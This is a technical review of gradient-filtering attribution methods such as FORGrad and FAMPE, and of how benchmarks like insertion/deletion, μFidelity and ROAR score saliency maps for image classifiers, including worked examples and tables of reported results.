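The 2023 version also offers a proof that filtering brings a noisy gradient closer to the true one. The proof assumes that the computed gradient is the true gradient plus noise and that the true gradient contains nothing above the cut-off, so filtering can only remove noise. But backpropagation computes the true gradient up to rounding error, and it is disputed whether that gradient's high frequencies matter.

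A filtered gradient does have an exact meaning of its own. Let $P$ be the filter and $e_i$ an image that is 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Because the filter is symmetric,

$$(Pg)_i=g\cdot(Pe_i)$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which the score changes as we add a smoothed spot at pixel $i$ instead of a single bright pixel. With a cut-off of 10, the spot is about 21 pixels wide, surrounded by faint ripples. FORGrad therefore resembles Occlusion with very small changes in brightness, and neither can show how an effect is divided among neighbouring pixels.

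FORGrad directly suppresses high frequencies in the attribution map, whereas SmoothGrad suppresses high frequencies in the model's function, as *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* describes. The two methods can be combined, but only FORGrad would change the map for the linear chessboard classifier.

### Scores before and after filtering

The table gives insertion-minus-deletion scores from Muzellec and colleagues, before and after filtering. VarGrad maps the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, whereas SmoothGrad maps the average. RISE uses no gradient, so it has only one score per network.

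| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | .18 → .28 | −.01 → .06 | .09 → .10 |
| Gradient × input | .20 → .26 | .05 → .06 | .16 → .16 |
| Integrated Gradients | .24 → .31 | .11 → .07 | .19 → .21 |
| SmoothGrad | .23 → .37 | .02 → .05 | .11 → .17 |
| VarGrad | .36 → .35 | −.09 → .01 | .16 → .15 |
| RISE | .41 | .13 | .18 |

One appendix table has .27 instead of .28 for the filtered raw gradient on ResNet50. The gains are largest on that network, where filtered SmoothGrad comes close to RISE in less than a tenth of the time. On the vision transformer, most gains are small, and of the methods shown, only SmoothGrad improves by more than .02.

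Tuning the cut-off to maximise the same score used to evaluate the maps almost guarantees some improvement. Using separate images for tuning and testing prevents the cut-off from fitting the quirks of particular photographs, but it does not remove any bias in the score. If insertion minus deletion favours smooth maps, the tuning will select a filter that benefits from this bias, and the advantage will carry over to new images.

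The result for Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt also suggests that small differences in the table are unreliable. If the search included no filtering as an option, the chosen filter must have scored at least as well as no filter on the tuning images. But it lowered the score from .11 to .07 on the test images. Either the score varies this much between sets of images or something else differed between tuning and testing. Several of the gains on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer are no larger than this drop.

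μFidelity, which played no part in the tuning, hardly changed on ResNet50. It went from .40 to .39 for the raw gradient, from .45 to .44 for SmoothGrad and from .39 to .38 for Integrated Gradients. The 2023 version had reported clear gains on this measure for every gradient method it tested on ResNet50, for example from .07 to .15 for the raw gradient. Since even the unfiltered values differ so much between versions, the settings must have changed. The later results give no independent support for the claim that filtering makes ResNet50 maps more accurate.

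Muzellec and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's constant fill value with uniform noise. They conclude that FORGrad remains effective. It still raised the raw gradient's score from .17 to .28, and it still improved SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, but by much less than before. SmoothGrad's gain shrank from .14 to .03 and Integrated Gradients' from .07 to .01. The paper prints a filtered score of .35 for gradient × input in this test, but subtracting the reported deletion area (.11) from the insertion area (.33) gives .22.

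The gain came almost entirely from insertion, so filtering helped to choose which pixels to add to an image but not which to remove. For the raw gradient, the insertion area rose from .27 to .37, while the deletion area got slightly worse, from .08 to .09. Deletion improved for only one of the seven gradient methods, Integrated Gradients, and only by .01.

The 2023 version shows how the score for gradient × input changes as the filter gets stronger. The score stays near its original value under a mild filter and rises only after the filter removes a good deal more. A mild filter would have been enough to fix pixel-by-pixel alternation, so the gain must also come from removing somewhat coarser structure, which could include patterns from pooling layers deeper in the network. Beyond the best cut-off, the maps spread too widely and the score falls.

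### Filtering before or after the map is made

Muzellec and colleagues also compared FORGrad with filtering the finished attribution map on ResNet50.

| Method | Unfiltered | Finished map filtered | Gradient filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | .18 | .28 | .28 |
| Gradient × input | .20 | .22 | .26 |
| Integrated Gradients | .24 | .26 | .31 |
| SmoothGrad | .23 | .32 | .37 |
| VarGrad | .36 | .34 | .35 |
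| SquareGrad | .36 | .36 | .36 |

The order of filtering and multiplication matters for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients because both multiply by the photograph as their last step. Filtering the gradient before that step keeps the photograph's edges, which filtering the finished map would remove, so the map has more fine detail. Filtering first scored higher for both methods, which is evidence that the benchmark score does not depend only on how smooth the map is.

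The gap for SmoothGrad is harder to explain. Filtering and averaging are both linear, so filtering each gradient before averaging gives the same result as filtering the average. The gap could come from a different cut-off or from a non-linear step, such as taking absolute values or reducing three colour channels to one.

SquareGrad, also called SmoothGrad-Squared, gives a different reason to doubt that the grain is uninformative. Squaring turns fine alternation into a positive score instead of removing it. Suppose the gradient alternates between 4 and −4 on an object and between 0.1 and −0.1 on the background. A low-pass filter gives about zero in both places. Squaring gives 16 on the object and 0.01 on the background, which correctly locates the object if the network relies on it.

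On ResNet50, unfiltered SquareGrad, which counts the strength of high-frequency gradients, scored .36, about as well as filtered SmoothGrad, which removes them and scored .37. The strength of these gradients may show where the important regions are, even if their sign at each pixel does not help. The comparison cannot establish this, because squaring also keeps the low-frequency part. A direct test would remove the low frequencies, square what remains and score the resulting map.

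### A re-test in 2026

While evaluating Ra-NEM, their own method, in which a trained network predicts the attribution map, Møller and colleagues added FORGrad to three gradient methods, including Grad-SHAP, a randomised relative of Integrated Gradients. They reported that filtering improved all three. They labelled the comparison as ResNet50, but the unfiltered values in that table do not match the ResNet50 values in their supplement.

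| Method | Unfiltered, as printed | Filtered, as printed | Unfiltered ResNet50 in the supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | .294 | .308 | .396 |
| Integrated Gradients | .374 | .407 | .397 |
| Grad-SHAP | .343 | .354 | .389 |

The unfiltered values in the table are averages over four networks (ResNet50, a small ConvNeXt, VGG16 and a vision transformer), except in the Ra-NEM row, which gives only the ResNet50 score. For saliency, the four scores are .396, .158, .296 and .325, which average .294. Ra-NEM is listed at .607, but its four-network average is .494.

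The re-test's result depends on whether the filtered values are also averages or are ResNet50 scores, as the label states. If they are averages, filtering raised the scores by .014 for saliency, .033 for Integrated Gradients and .011 for Grad-SHAP, much smaller gains than Muzellec and colleagues measured on ResNet50. If they are ResNet50 scores, filtering lowered saliency by .088 and Grad-SHAP by .035, and raised Integrated Gradients by only .010.

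Møller and colleagues do not report the cut-off they used or say whether they tuned it for their own networks. A cut-off taken from a different network or code library could be far from the best one. The re-test is therefore not clear evidence against the large gains on ResNet50, but it does not confirm them either. Its unfiltered saliency maps scored .396 on that network, while Muzellec and colleagues measured .18 without filtering and .28 with it. Differences in the network and the benchmark settings evidently affect the score more than the filter does.

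### Perturbing low and high image frequencies separately

FORGrad can only remove high frequencies, so its tuning can never reveal that a network's high frequencies deserve more weight. Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, present a method, FAMPE, that can shift the weight in either direction. It acts on the frequencies of the image rather than those of the gradient:

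1. Take the Fourier transform of the image, after adding some pixel noise, and split it into two bands. The boundary is the lowest frequency below which 90% of the image's energy lies, leaving out its average brightness.
2. Multiply the low band by a weight $\alpha$ and the high band by $1-\alpha$. Also multiply each band by its own random factors close to 1.
3. Transform back, repeat this 20 times, and average the gradients of the classification loss over the 20 altered images.
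4. Change every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, and give each pixel a score equal to its change times its average gradient.
5. Repeat for 10 steps and add up the scores.

At $\alpha=1$ the altered images are blurred, and at $\alpha=0$ they contain only edges and texture. An earlier method, AttEXplore, follows the same steps without splitting the frequencies. When Yavari and colleagues switched off the split in FAMPE, its scores matched AttEXplore's to within 0.003 on all five networks, so other differences in the code do not explain their results.

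They varied $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives only the area under the insertion curve, where higher is better. Inception-v3 is a convolutional network, and MaxViT-T is a vision transformer with some convolutional layers.

| Network | High band only, α = 0 | Low band only, α = 1 | Best α | Score at best α | AttEXplore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | .469 | .406 | 0.4 | .531 | .532 |
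| ResNet-50 | .253 | .334 | 0.7 | .358 | .345 |
| VGG-16 | .218 | .276 | 0.8 | .291 | .280 |
| MaxViT-T | .429 | .357 | 0.1 | .442 | .383 |
| ViT-B/16 | .320 | .469 | 0.8 | .503 | .477 |

Using one band alone never gave the best score. The worst value of $\alpha$ scored 19% to 36% below the best, depending on the network. Yavari and colleagues emphasise that two of the five networks favour the high band, a preference that a low-pass filter such as FORGrad cannot represent.

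Inception-v3 has a very weak preference, scoring .5314 at $\alpha=0.4$ and .5298 when both bands have equal weight. MaxViT-T is the only network with a strong preference for high frequencies, while ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 lean toward low frequencies. This split does not match the division between convolutional networks and transformers. On MaxViT-T, the best $\alpha$ for an image was almost unrelated to how much fine detail the image contained, so the preference seems to come mainly from the network.

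These results do not directly contradict FORGrad, because FAMPE filters the image while FORGrad filters the gradient. A network's gradient at a blurred image can be just as grainy as its gradient at the original. For example, the linear chessboard classifier has the same gradient at both images. FAMPE shows which altered images produce gradients that rank pixels well, but it does not show whether the high map frequencies in those gradients are useful.

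The weights also change the image much more than the random factors do, since those factors typically differ from 1 by only about 6%. At $\alpha=0.1$, the network receives a picture with strong outlines and faint shading, unlike its training images. MaxViT-T may respond to such pictures very differently than to ordinary photographs. Yavari and colleagues acknowledge that their ablation does not separate the effect of reweighting the image from that of the random perturbation.

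They chose the best $\alpha$ on the same 1,000 images that they used for the final scores, which somewhat inflates the gains. But neighbouring values of $\alpha$ also beat AttEXplore on the four networks where FAMPE improved, so the gains do not depend on a single value.

As an independent check, they compared the maps with boxes people had drawn around the objects. On MaxViT-T, the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box for 69.2% of images, up from 64.4% with AttEXplore. On Inception-v3, the share fell from 89.4% to 87.2%. They then chose $\alpha$ separately for each image using a shortened insertion test. This raised the insertion score on all five networks, but it improved agreement with the boxes in only three of ten comparisons and reduced it in one.

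A map can correctly highlight evidence outside the box, so weaker agreement with the box does not prove that a map is worse. But the experiment shows that tuning a method on insertion can raise its score without making it better at finding the object. Yavari and colleagues recommend checking any method tuned this way against an independent measure. FORGrad tunes its cut-off on insertion minus deletion, and its clearest gains are on that score.

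## Benchmark scores and what they reward

Muzellec and colleagues tried to explain why black-box methods outperform gradient methods on benchmarks, though in their own results it is mainly RISE that does. The table gives their unfiltered scores on ResNet50, with removed pixels set either to zero or to uniform noise. Sobol and HSIC, two other black-box methods, hide many regions at random like RISE, but then use a statistical measure of how strongly the output depends on each region.

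| Method | Insertion minus deletion, zero fill | Insertion minus deletion, noise fill | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | .18 | .17 | .40 |
| Gradient × input | .20 | .15 | .36 |
| Integrated Gradients | .24 | .06 | .39 |
| SmoothGrad | .23 | .18 | .45 |
| Guided backpropagation | .31 | .28 | .45 |
| VarGrad | .36 | .16 | .46 |
| SquareGrad | .36 | .17 | .45 |
| Grad-CAM | .31 | .30 | .40 |
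| Occlusion | .20 | .20 | .39 |
| HSIC | .33 | .36 | .47 |
| Sobol | .34 | .33 | .47 |
| RISE | .41 | .34 | .34 |

With zero fill, RISE scores highest, but Occlusion only ties with gradient × input, and VarGrad and SquareGrad beat both Sobol and HSIC. RISE comes last on μFidelity.

Noise fill gives the perturbation methods a clearer lead. VarGrad and SquareGrad lose more than half their scores and Integrated Gradients loses three quarters, while no perturbation method loses more than .07. HSIC, RISE and Sobol then beat every gradient method. The raw gradient's score is printed as .17, but subtracting its deletion area (.08) from its insertion area (.27) gives .19. This small discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison.

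On the other two networks, Integrated Gradients scores about as high as RISE, as the earlier unfiltered scores showed. HSIC scores slightly lower on ConvNeXt (.08) and slightly higher on the vision transformer (.20). Occlusion scores .09 on the vision transformer, no better than the raw gradient.

### Results on four networks

Møller and colleagues scored nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. They deleted pixels by setting them to zero and inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the image. The table shows five of the methods. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

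| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | .396 | .296 | .158 | .325 | .294 |
| Integrated Gradients | .397 | .313 | .332 | .456 | .374 |
| Grad-CAM++ | .484 | .502 | .321 | .254 | .390 |
| RISE | .568 | .532 | .253 | .336 | .422 |
| Ra-NEM | .607 | .395 | .468 | .506 | .494 |

RISE scores far higher than Integrated Gradients on ResNet50 and VGG16 but well below it on ConvNeXt and ViT. On ViT, it scores barely higher than the raw gradient. Møller and colleagues suggest that RISE's bias towards connected regions suits ResNet50 and VGG16 but not networks that process an image in patches. Running RISE with smaller cells would test this.

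Which method does better on ConvNeXt also depends on the test. In a second experiment, Møller and colleagues set pixels to zero in ranked order until the predicted class changed. RISE did better here, since its ranking required zeroing 43.8% of the image, compared with 53.2% for Integrated Gradients.

Rankings of attribution methods by how well they locate the object also transfer poorly between networks. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by how often a map's highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The rankings from any two networks had an average correlation of .35, where 1 would mean the same order. SmoothGrad had the best average rank, ahead of Occlusion, RISE and LIME.

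### Methods that resemble the test

RISE and the insertion test both hide parts of the image and check which visible pixels keep the class probability high, so they measure nearly the same thing. Muzellec and colleagues acknowledge that this may be one reason black-box methods score higher, and give Occlusion and the deletion test as an example of a similarly matched pair.

Occlusion's low score shows that roughly matching the benchmark's procedure is not enough to score well. Occlusion covers one patch at a time, so it can miss evidence that two separate regions share, such as a dog's two ears. The deletion test eventually removes both. RISE, Sobol and HSIC also hide many regions at once, which is closer to what the deletion and insertion tests do.

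Ra-NEM takes this resemblance to its limit by training on insertion, one half of the benchmark score. A small masking network reads the classifier's internal activations and outputs an attribution map. The classifier itself stays fixed. Training repeats three steps:

1. Choose a number $k$ at random and keep the $k$ pixels with the highest scores in the map.
2. Replace the other pixels with zeros, a blurred copy of the image, or noise.
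3. Run the classifier on the result, and adjust the masking network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the original image.

For an image with $d$ pixels, the area under the insertion curve is

$$\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}p\big(x\text{ with only the top }k\text{ pixels kept}\big)$$

where $p$ is the class probability. Averaging over random values of $k$ estimates this area without bias. Møller and colleagues treat deletion as the same problem, but their formula for it removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. The usual deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and the training steps above do not optimise that score directly. Selecting the top $k$ pixels has no useful derivative, so Møller and colleagues add random noise to the ranking and use a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Training for ResNet50 took about 12 minutes on 10,000 images.

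Ra-NEM averages .494 and RISE averages .422. Ra-NEM ranks first on three of the four networks but fifth on VGG16. On ResNet50, its lead over RISE is the only one that Møller and colleagues do not list as highly significant.

This result proves that some ranking scores better than RISE's on the benchmark, so RISE's score is not close to the maximum. It also shows that Ra-NEM's top-ranked pixels are often enough to keep the class probability high when the rest of the image is missing. But it does not show that the original decision depended on those pixels more than on others. Suppose a classifier can recognise a hammer equally well by its head or its handle. A map that ranks the whole handle first will get a high insertion score, even though the head contributed just as much to the decision.

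Ra-NEM's success counts against the simple criticism that the benchmark always prefers the smoothest map. In Møller and colleagues' examples, RISE produces round smears while Ra-NEM picks out finer features, such as the outline of a hammer's head. But they did not measure the maps' spatial frequency, and some of the fine detail could come from training on masked images. *Learn to Rank* also trains a network to rank pixels and reports insertion and deletion scores, so high scores on these tests increasingly reflect direct optimisation.

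### Why the fill value changes the winner

A linear classifier shows why no map can be best for every fill. Replacing pixel $i$ with a fill value $g_i$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i-g_i)$. If a benchmark removes the pixels in the order $u_1,\dots,u_d$ and adds up the scores after every step, the total is

$$d\,f(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{d}(d-j+1)\,w_{u_j}(x_{u_j}-g_{u_j})$$

A pixel removed early affects more steps, so the total is lowest when the pixels whose removal causes the largest drops go first. If pixel A has value 0.9 and weight 1, and pixel B has value 0.2 and weight 3, gradient × input ranks A first (0.9 against 0.6), while the raw gradient ranks B first (3 against 1).

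| Change to the removed pixel | Effect of changing A | Effect of changing B | Best first removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | score falls by 0.9 | score falls by 0.6 | A |
| Set to 0.5 | score falls by 0.4 | score rises by 0.9 | A |
| Darken by 0.1 | score falls by 0.1 | score falls by 0.3 | B |

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) proves that when removed pixels are set to zero, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE all give the best order for a linear classifier, provided Occlusion and RISE treat each pixel separately. The paper also claims that the raw gradient and SmoothGrad are best if the benchmark instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel, but that proof has a sign error. The noise brightens pixels by 0.5 on average, which raises the score wherever the weight is positive, so the raw gradient gives the worst deletion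 order. The raw gradient would be best if the fill darkened every pixel equally. The paper's broader conclusion, that the best order depends on the fill, still holds.

For the linear classifier, Integrated Gradients is best when its baseline image matches the benchmark's fill. This may help explain why its score fell from .24 to .06 when Muzellec and colleagues switched the fill from zeros to noise. Because Integrated Gradients usually has a black baseline, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the dataset's average colour as the fill to avoid such a match.

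Deep networks show the same instability. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50 with 11 fills, including noise, constant colours and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill. The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, as measured by the distance between an image's internal activations and those of the nearest training image. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

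Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill. Picard and colleagues argue that it rewards maps that quickly make the image recognisable to the network. A smooth map that finds the object probably has an advantage because it restores a whole piece of the object early, while a grainy map restores scattered dots. This would fit the earlier finding that filtering the gradient improved insertion scores but hardly changed deletion scores.

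### Does subtracting the scores fix the problem?

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found contradictory rankings for three common methods using pixel flipping, a general name for tests that remove pixels in ranked order. They removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked areas first, and filled the holes either from a random training image or with plausible content generated by a diffusion model. The table lists the methods from best to worst.

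| Areas removed first | Fill from a training image | Fill from a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | Integrated Gradients, LRP, raw gradient | LRP, raw gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Lowest-ranked | LRP, raw gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, raw gradient |

LRP beats the raw gradient in all four tests. Integrated Gradients ranks first in some and last in the others, so LRP's lead over the raw gradient is more consistent here than its rank relative to Integrated Gradients.

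Blücher and colleagues propose taking the score for removing the lowest-ranked pixels first and subtracting the score for removing the highest-ranked first. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, so the result is insertion minus deletion with the same fill for both. A fill that damages every image lowers both curves, and the subtraction cancels the shared damage. Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing image areas.

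Picard and colleagues computed the same difference for 12 attribution methods and 10 fills, and the ranking still changed with the fill. They think Blücher and colleagues found a stable ranking because their tests lacked fills that remove information thoroughly. Subtracting the scores can cancel damage that is the same for all maps, but not the extra damage some fills do when the removed pixels are scattered, or the advantage others give to a particular method's baseline.

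A fill comparison by Møller and colleagues on ConvNeXt also shows how much the setup matters.

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | .266 | .267 | .198 |
| Integrated Gradients | .138 | .191 | .160 |
| Ra-NEM | .429 | .466 | .261 |

They point out that the ranking stays the same across the three fills. But RISE beats Integrated Gradients in every column, while Integrated Gradients won by .332 to .253 in their main ConvNeXt results. Those results combine zero fill for deletion with blur for insertion. Either combining two fills reverses the order, or some other setting changed between the experiments. The main ConvNeXt result is therefore weak evidence that Integrated Gradients is more accurate than RISE on that network.

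A benchmark score also depends partly on how well the classifier tolerates blank patches, which varies with its training. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks. The one trained with heavy image augmentation had learned to ignore blank patches and often recognised the object in heavily covered images, while the standard one did not. Møller and colleagues used different pretrained networks from Muzellec and colleagues, which may partly explain the gap noted earlier between their raw-gradient scores on ResNet50.

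### Random maps and scattered holes

Muzellec and colleagues checked whether their scores favour smooth or grainy maps by testing random maps, which contain no information about the classifier, on 1,000 images. Each smooth map had one blob at a random position, and each grainy map had a blob's pixels scattered over the whole image.

| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity |
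|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | .127 | .316 | .189 | .390 |
| Random blob | .205 | .187 | −.018 | .140 |
| Random scattered pixels | .138 | .179 | .041 | .310 |

Scattered pixels do better than blobs on both scores, so the experiment provides no evidence of a bias towards smooth maps. Muzellec and colleagues find no clear bias in the insertion-minus-deletion score, but they conclude that μFidelity favours maps with high-frequency content.

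The separate insertion and deletion areas are more informative than the difference between them. The two kinds of random map score almost the same on insertion, but scattered pixels score much better on deletion. The raw gradient's deletion area is only .011 better than that of random scattered pixels, so nearly all its advantage over them comes from insertion. When a benchmark deletes a raw gradient's top pixels, the scattered holes themselves may cause much of the drop in the model's output.

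*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this problem pixel isolation. Its experiments on VGG-16 masked about 9,000 pixels, or 18% of the image, and used random masking as a control. The paper concludes that both the lost information and the unnatural pattern of isolated pixels lower the class score. A large drop after deletion therefore does not show that the removed pixels supported the class.

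Samek and colleagues tried to avoid visible holes by filling the removed regions from the surrounding image. Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest then lowered the class score fastest at first, but the decline later stalled. They link the early drop to adversarial examples, in which small changes fool a network, and note that Occlusion and LRP avoid this problem. Which method ranks first may therefore depend on how much of the image the benchmark removes.

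The μFidelity results are also hard to interpret. A random map's correlation with the changes in the output should average near zero, yet scattered pixels scored .310, close to RISE's .34 on ResNet50. Something other than information about the classifier must contribute to this score, so RISE's last place on μFidelity is weak evidence against its maps.

Other settings for this kind of correlation can give all methods similar scores. Nishankar and colleagues found average correlations between −.072 and .085 across 13 methods and eight networks, with a typical standard deviation of about .23 between images. With their statistical test, they could not rule out that all methods perform equally. Each set of pixels contained only 224, less than half a percent of the image, so the changes in output may have been too small to measure reliably.

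Random maps also cannot show how blurring affects an informative map, because a random blob usually covers the wrong place. Blurring an informative map can gather its scattered high scores into a region on the object, which could raise the insertion score even if the original fine detail was correct. Testing this requires blurring real attribution maps.

### Retraining the network

Retraining offers a way to separate lost information from the shock of an unnatural image. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. It has three steps:

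1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with a constant value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network is trained on images with pixels removed, so a large loss of accuracy should mean that those pixels carried information about the class. The raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and sometimes worse. SmoothGrad did not improve on single gradients, but VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than random. This agrees with the zero-fill scores from Muzellec and colleagues, but not with their noise-fill scores, where VarGrad and SquareGrad score about the same as the raw gradient.

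ROAR, however, tests whether a new network can still identify the class, while an attribution map is supposed to explain the original network. If the original network relies on a bird's beak and ignores its equally distinctive feet, a correct map highlights the beak. Once the beak is removed, a new network can learn to use the feet instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct map scores poorly.

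The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a map highlights the whole bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that a new network can recognise. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that with a constant fill, the masks alone contain almost as much information about the class as the altered images. The paper introduces ROAD (Remove and Debias), a variant that fills each hole with noisy values interpolated from nearby pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that this fill hides the mask's shape, so a network cannot use it to predict the class.

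Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that retraining reverses the advantage of scattered pixels. They removed half of each image at random in CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed one block. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. A retrained network can apparently infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing area. When Muzellec and colleagues tested removal without retraining, removing scattered pixels did more damage than removing a blob. The datasets and methods differ, but the results suggest that retraining can turn a bias towards scattered maps into one towards connected maps.

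Song and colleagues also blurred attribution maps before scoring them, a test that random maps cannot replace. They used three datasets, nine kinds of map (including simple baselines) and three removal rates, for 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. A filter that replaces each value in a map with the largest one nearby improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size, and some differences were small. The improvement was clearest on the bird photographs, and the results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive.

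Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, because it uses only the finished map. Song and colleagues prove that a score can improve even when processing destroys all the map's information about the classifier. In their example, an image has two pixels that are independently 0 or 1, and its class equals the first pixel. The original map ranks either the first or the second pixel higher, depending on the model. The processed map always ranks the first pixel higher, so it contains no information about the model. With the processed map, ROAR always removes the pixel that determines the class, so that map gets the better score.

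This proof doesn't show that blurring makes real maps less accurate. Averaging several noisy thermometer readings adds no information either, but it usually gives a better estimate of the temperature. Blurring may correct errors in a grainy map if neighbouring pixels matter about equally. If they don't, blurring can raise the score while hiding correct detail. ROAR and ROAD cannot distinguish these cases. Images with planted features, covered in the next section, test this more directly.

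The retraining studies also leave the comparison with perturbation methods open. Song and colleagues tested gradient methods, Grad-CAM and simple baselines, but not Occlusion or RISE, probably partly because of the computation required. At the speed Muzellec and colleagues measured, computing RISE maps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 93 days on one graphics card, before any retraining.

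## Tests of whether classifiers use fine image detail

Researchers can test a classifier's use of fine detail by changing the frequencies in its input images and measuring its accuracy, which requires no attribution map. The results need careful interpretation because an ordinary network can fail to use class information in fine detail, and a network can also depend on detail that it could have learned to do without.

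### Removing fine detail

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017), Jo and Bengio trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They made two filtered copies of each dataset. The low-pass copy of CIFAR-10 keeps only waves of up to 11 cycles across the 32-pixel image, about 37% of all waves, and people can still recognise the objects. The other copy lacks a random 10% of the waves, the same ones in every image. The table gives the CIFAR-10 test errors, in percent, for a 200-layer network.

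| Training images | Ordinary test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.22 | 23.37 | 11.26 |
| Low-pass | 6.35 | 7.07 | 17.09 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47 | 34.19 | 5.90 |
| All three | 5.37 | 7.25 | 6.30 |

The network trained on ordinary images made more than four times as many errors on images without fine detail, so its answers depended on that detail. Some of the rise probably comes from the faint ripples that a sharp cut-off leaves around edges, which were unfamiliar to the network. A network trained on randomly filtered images misclassifies only 5.90% of them, so random filtering removes very little information, yet it doubled the ordinary network's errors.

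The network trained on all three kinds of image gives a better estimate of how much fine detail helps, and it lost only 1.9 points when that detail was removed. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce a network that relies on fine detail even though coarser information would work almost as well. Depth made little difference, as a 92-layer network had a similar gap.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran similar tests on ImageNet in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. A ResNet-50 with a low-pass filter as its first step classified 70.8% of the images correctly, against 76.2% for the ordinary network. The filter kept only 4% of the waves in a 224-pixel image, those of up to 22 cycles in each direction. Other networks, trained and tested on severely high-pass filtered images, exceeded 50% accuracy, although people can hardly see the remaining detail unless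 it is rescaled.

Fine detail therefore contains a lot of information about the class, though much of it is also present at coarser scales. However, these networks received only filtered images, so their accuracy doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on fine detail versus coarse detail. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) argues that ordinary networks use the high-frequency part of an image, and that this is why their behaviour on new images can seem unintuitive to people.

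The frequencies that a network uses also depend on its training data. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, summarise a Fourier analysis of shortcuts, which are cues that happen to separate the classes in a dataset. In that analysis, networks tended to rely on whichever frequency best distinguished the classes. A network trained to tell apart two fabrics with different weaves might therefore use the finest detail.

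For newer architectures, the evidence here comes from attribution scores, which are less direct than accuracy. Yavari and colleagues found that the most useful balance between coarse and fine detail varied between networks and between images. On each of their five networks, no single weighting was best for more than 26% of the images.

### Adding faint waves

Yin and colleagues also tested sensitivity by adding one wave at a time to an image:

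$$\tilde x = x + r\,v\,U_{u,v'}$$

Here $U_{u,v'}$ is a wave with $u$ horizontal and $v'$ vertical cycles, scaled to length 1. Its strength is $v$, and its sign $r$ is randomly 1 or −1. They repeated this for many waves and plotted the error rate for each. On ImageNet, the wave typically changed a pixel by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some waves reduced its accuracy to below 30%. *AugMix* (2019) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where high-frequency waves raised the error rate above 80% and low-frequency waves had little effect.

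These waves are far stronger than the fine detail in most photographs. Jo and Bengio note that the power of a wave in natural images falls roughly with the square of its frequency. The fine patterns in a real photograph may therefore be too faint to have much effect.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows how far sensitivity and contribution can differ. Suppose the inputs are the strengths of a slow wave and a fast wave in the image, and that these strengths are independent and normally distributed within each class. The best weight for each input is then the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class.

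| | Slow wave | Fast wave |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 10 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 10 | 0.1 |
| Best weight | 0.1 | 10 |
| Contribution to the gap between the classes' average scores | 1 | 1 |

The fast wave is faint but reliable, so the classifier gives it a large weight. Without the fast wave, accuracy falls from 76% to 69%, so the classifier does use fine detail. But the gradient exaggerates how much, because it is 100 times larger for the fast wave even though both waves contribute equally. Two of the rival explanations are therefore true of this classifier. Deep networks are not linear, but ordinary training similarly pushes them to amplify faint, reliable patterns.

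### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make the classifier fail. Among small changes of equal size, a change along the gradient moves the score the most. In the example with two waves, changing the fast wave by 0.1 brings an average image to the border between the classes. A classifier that used only the slow wave would require a change of 5.

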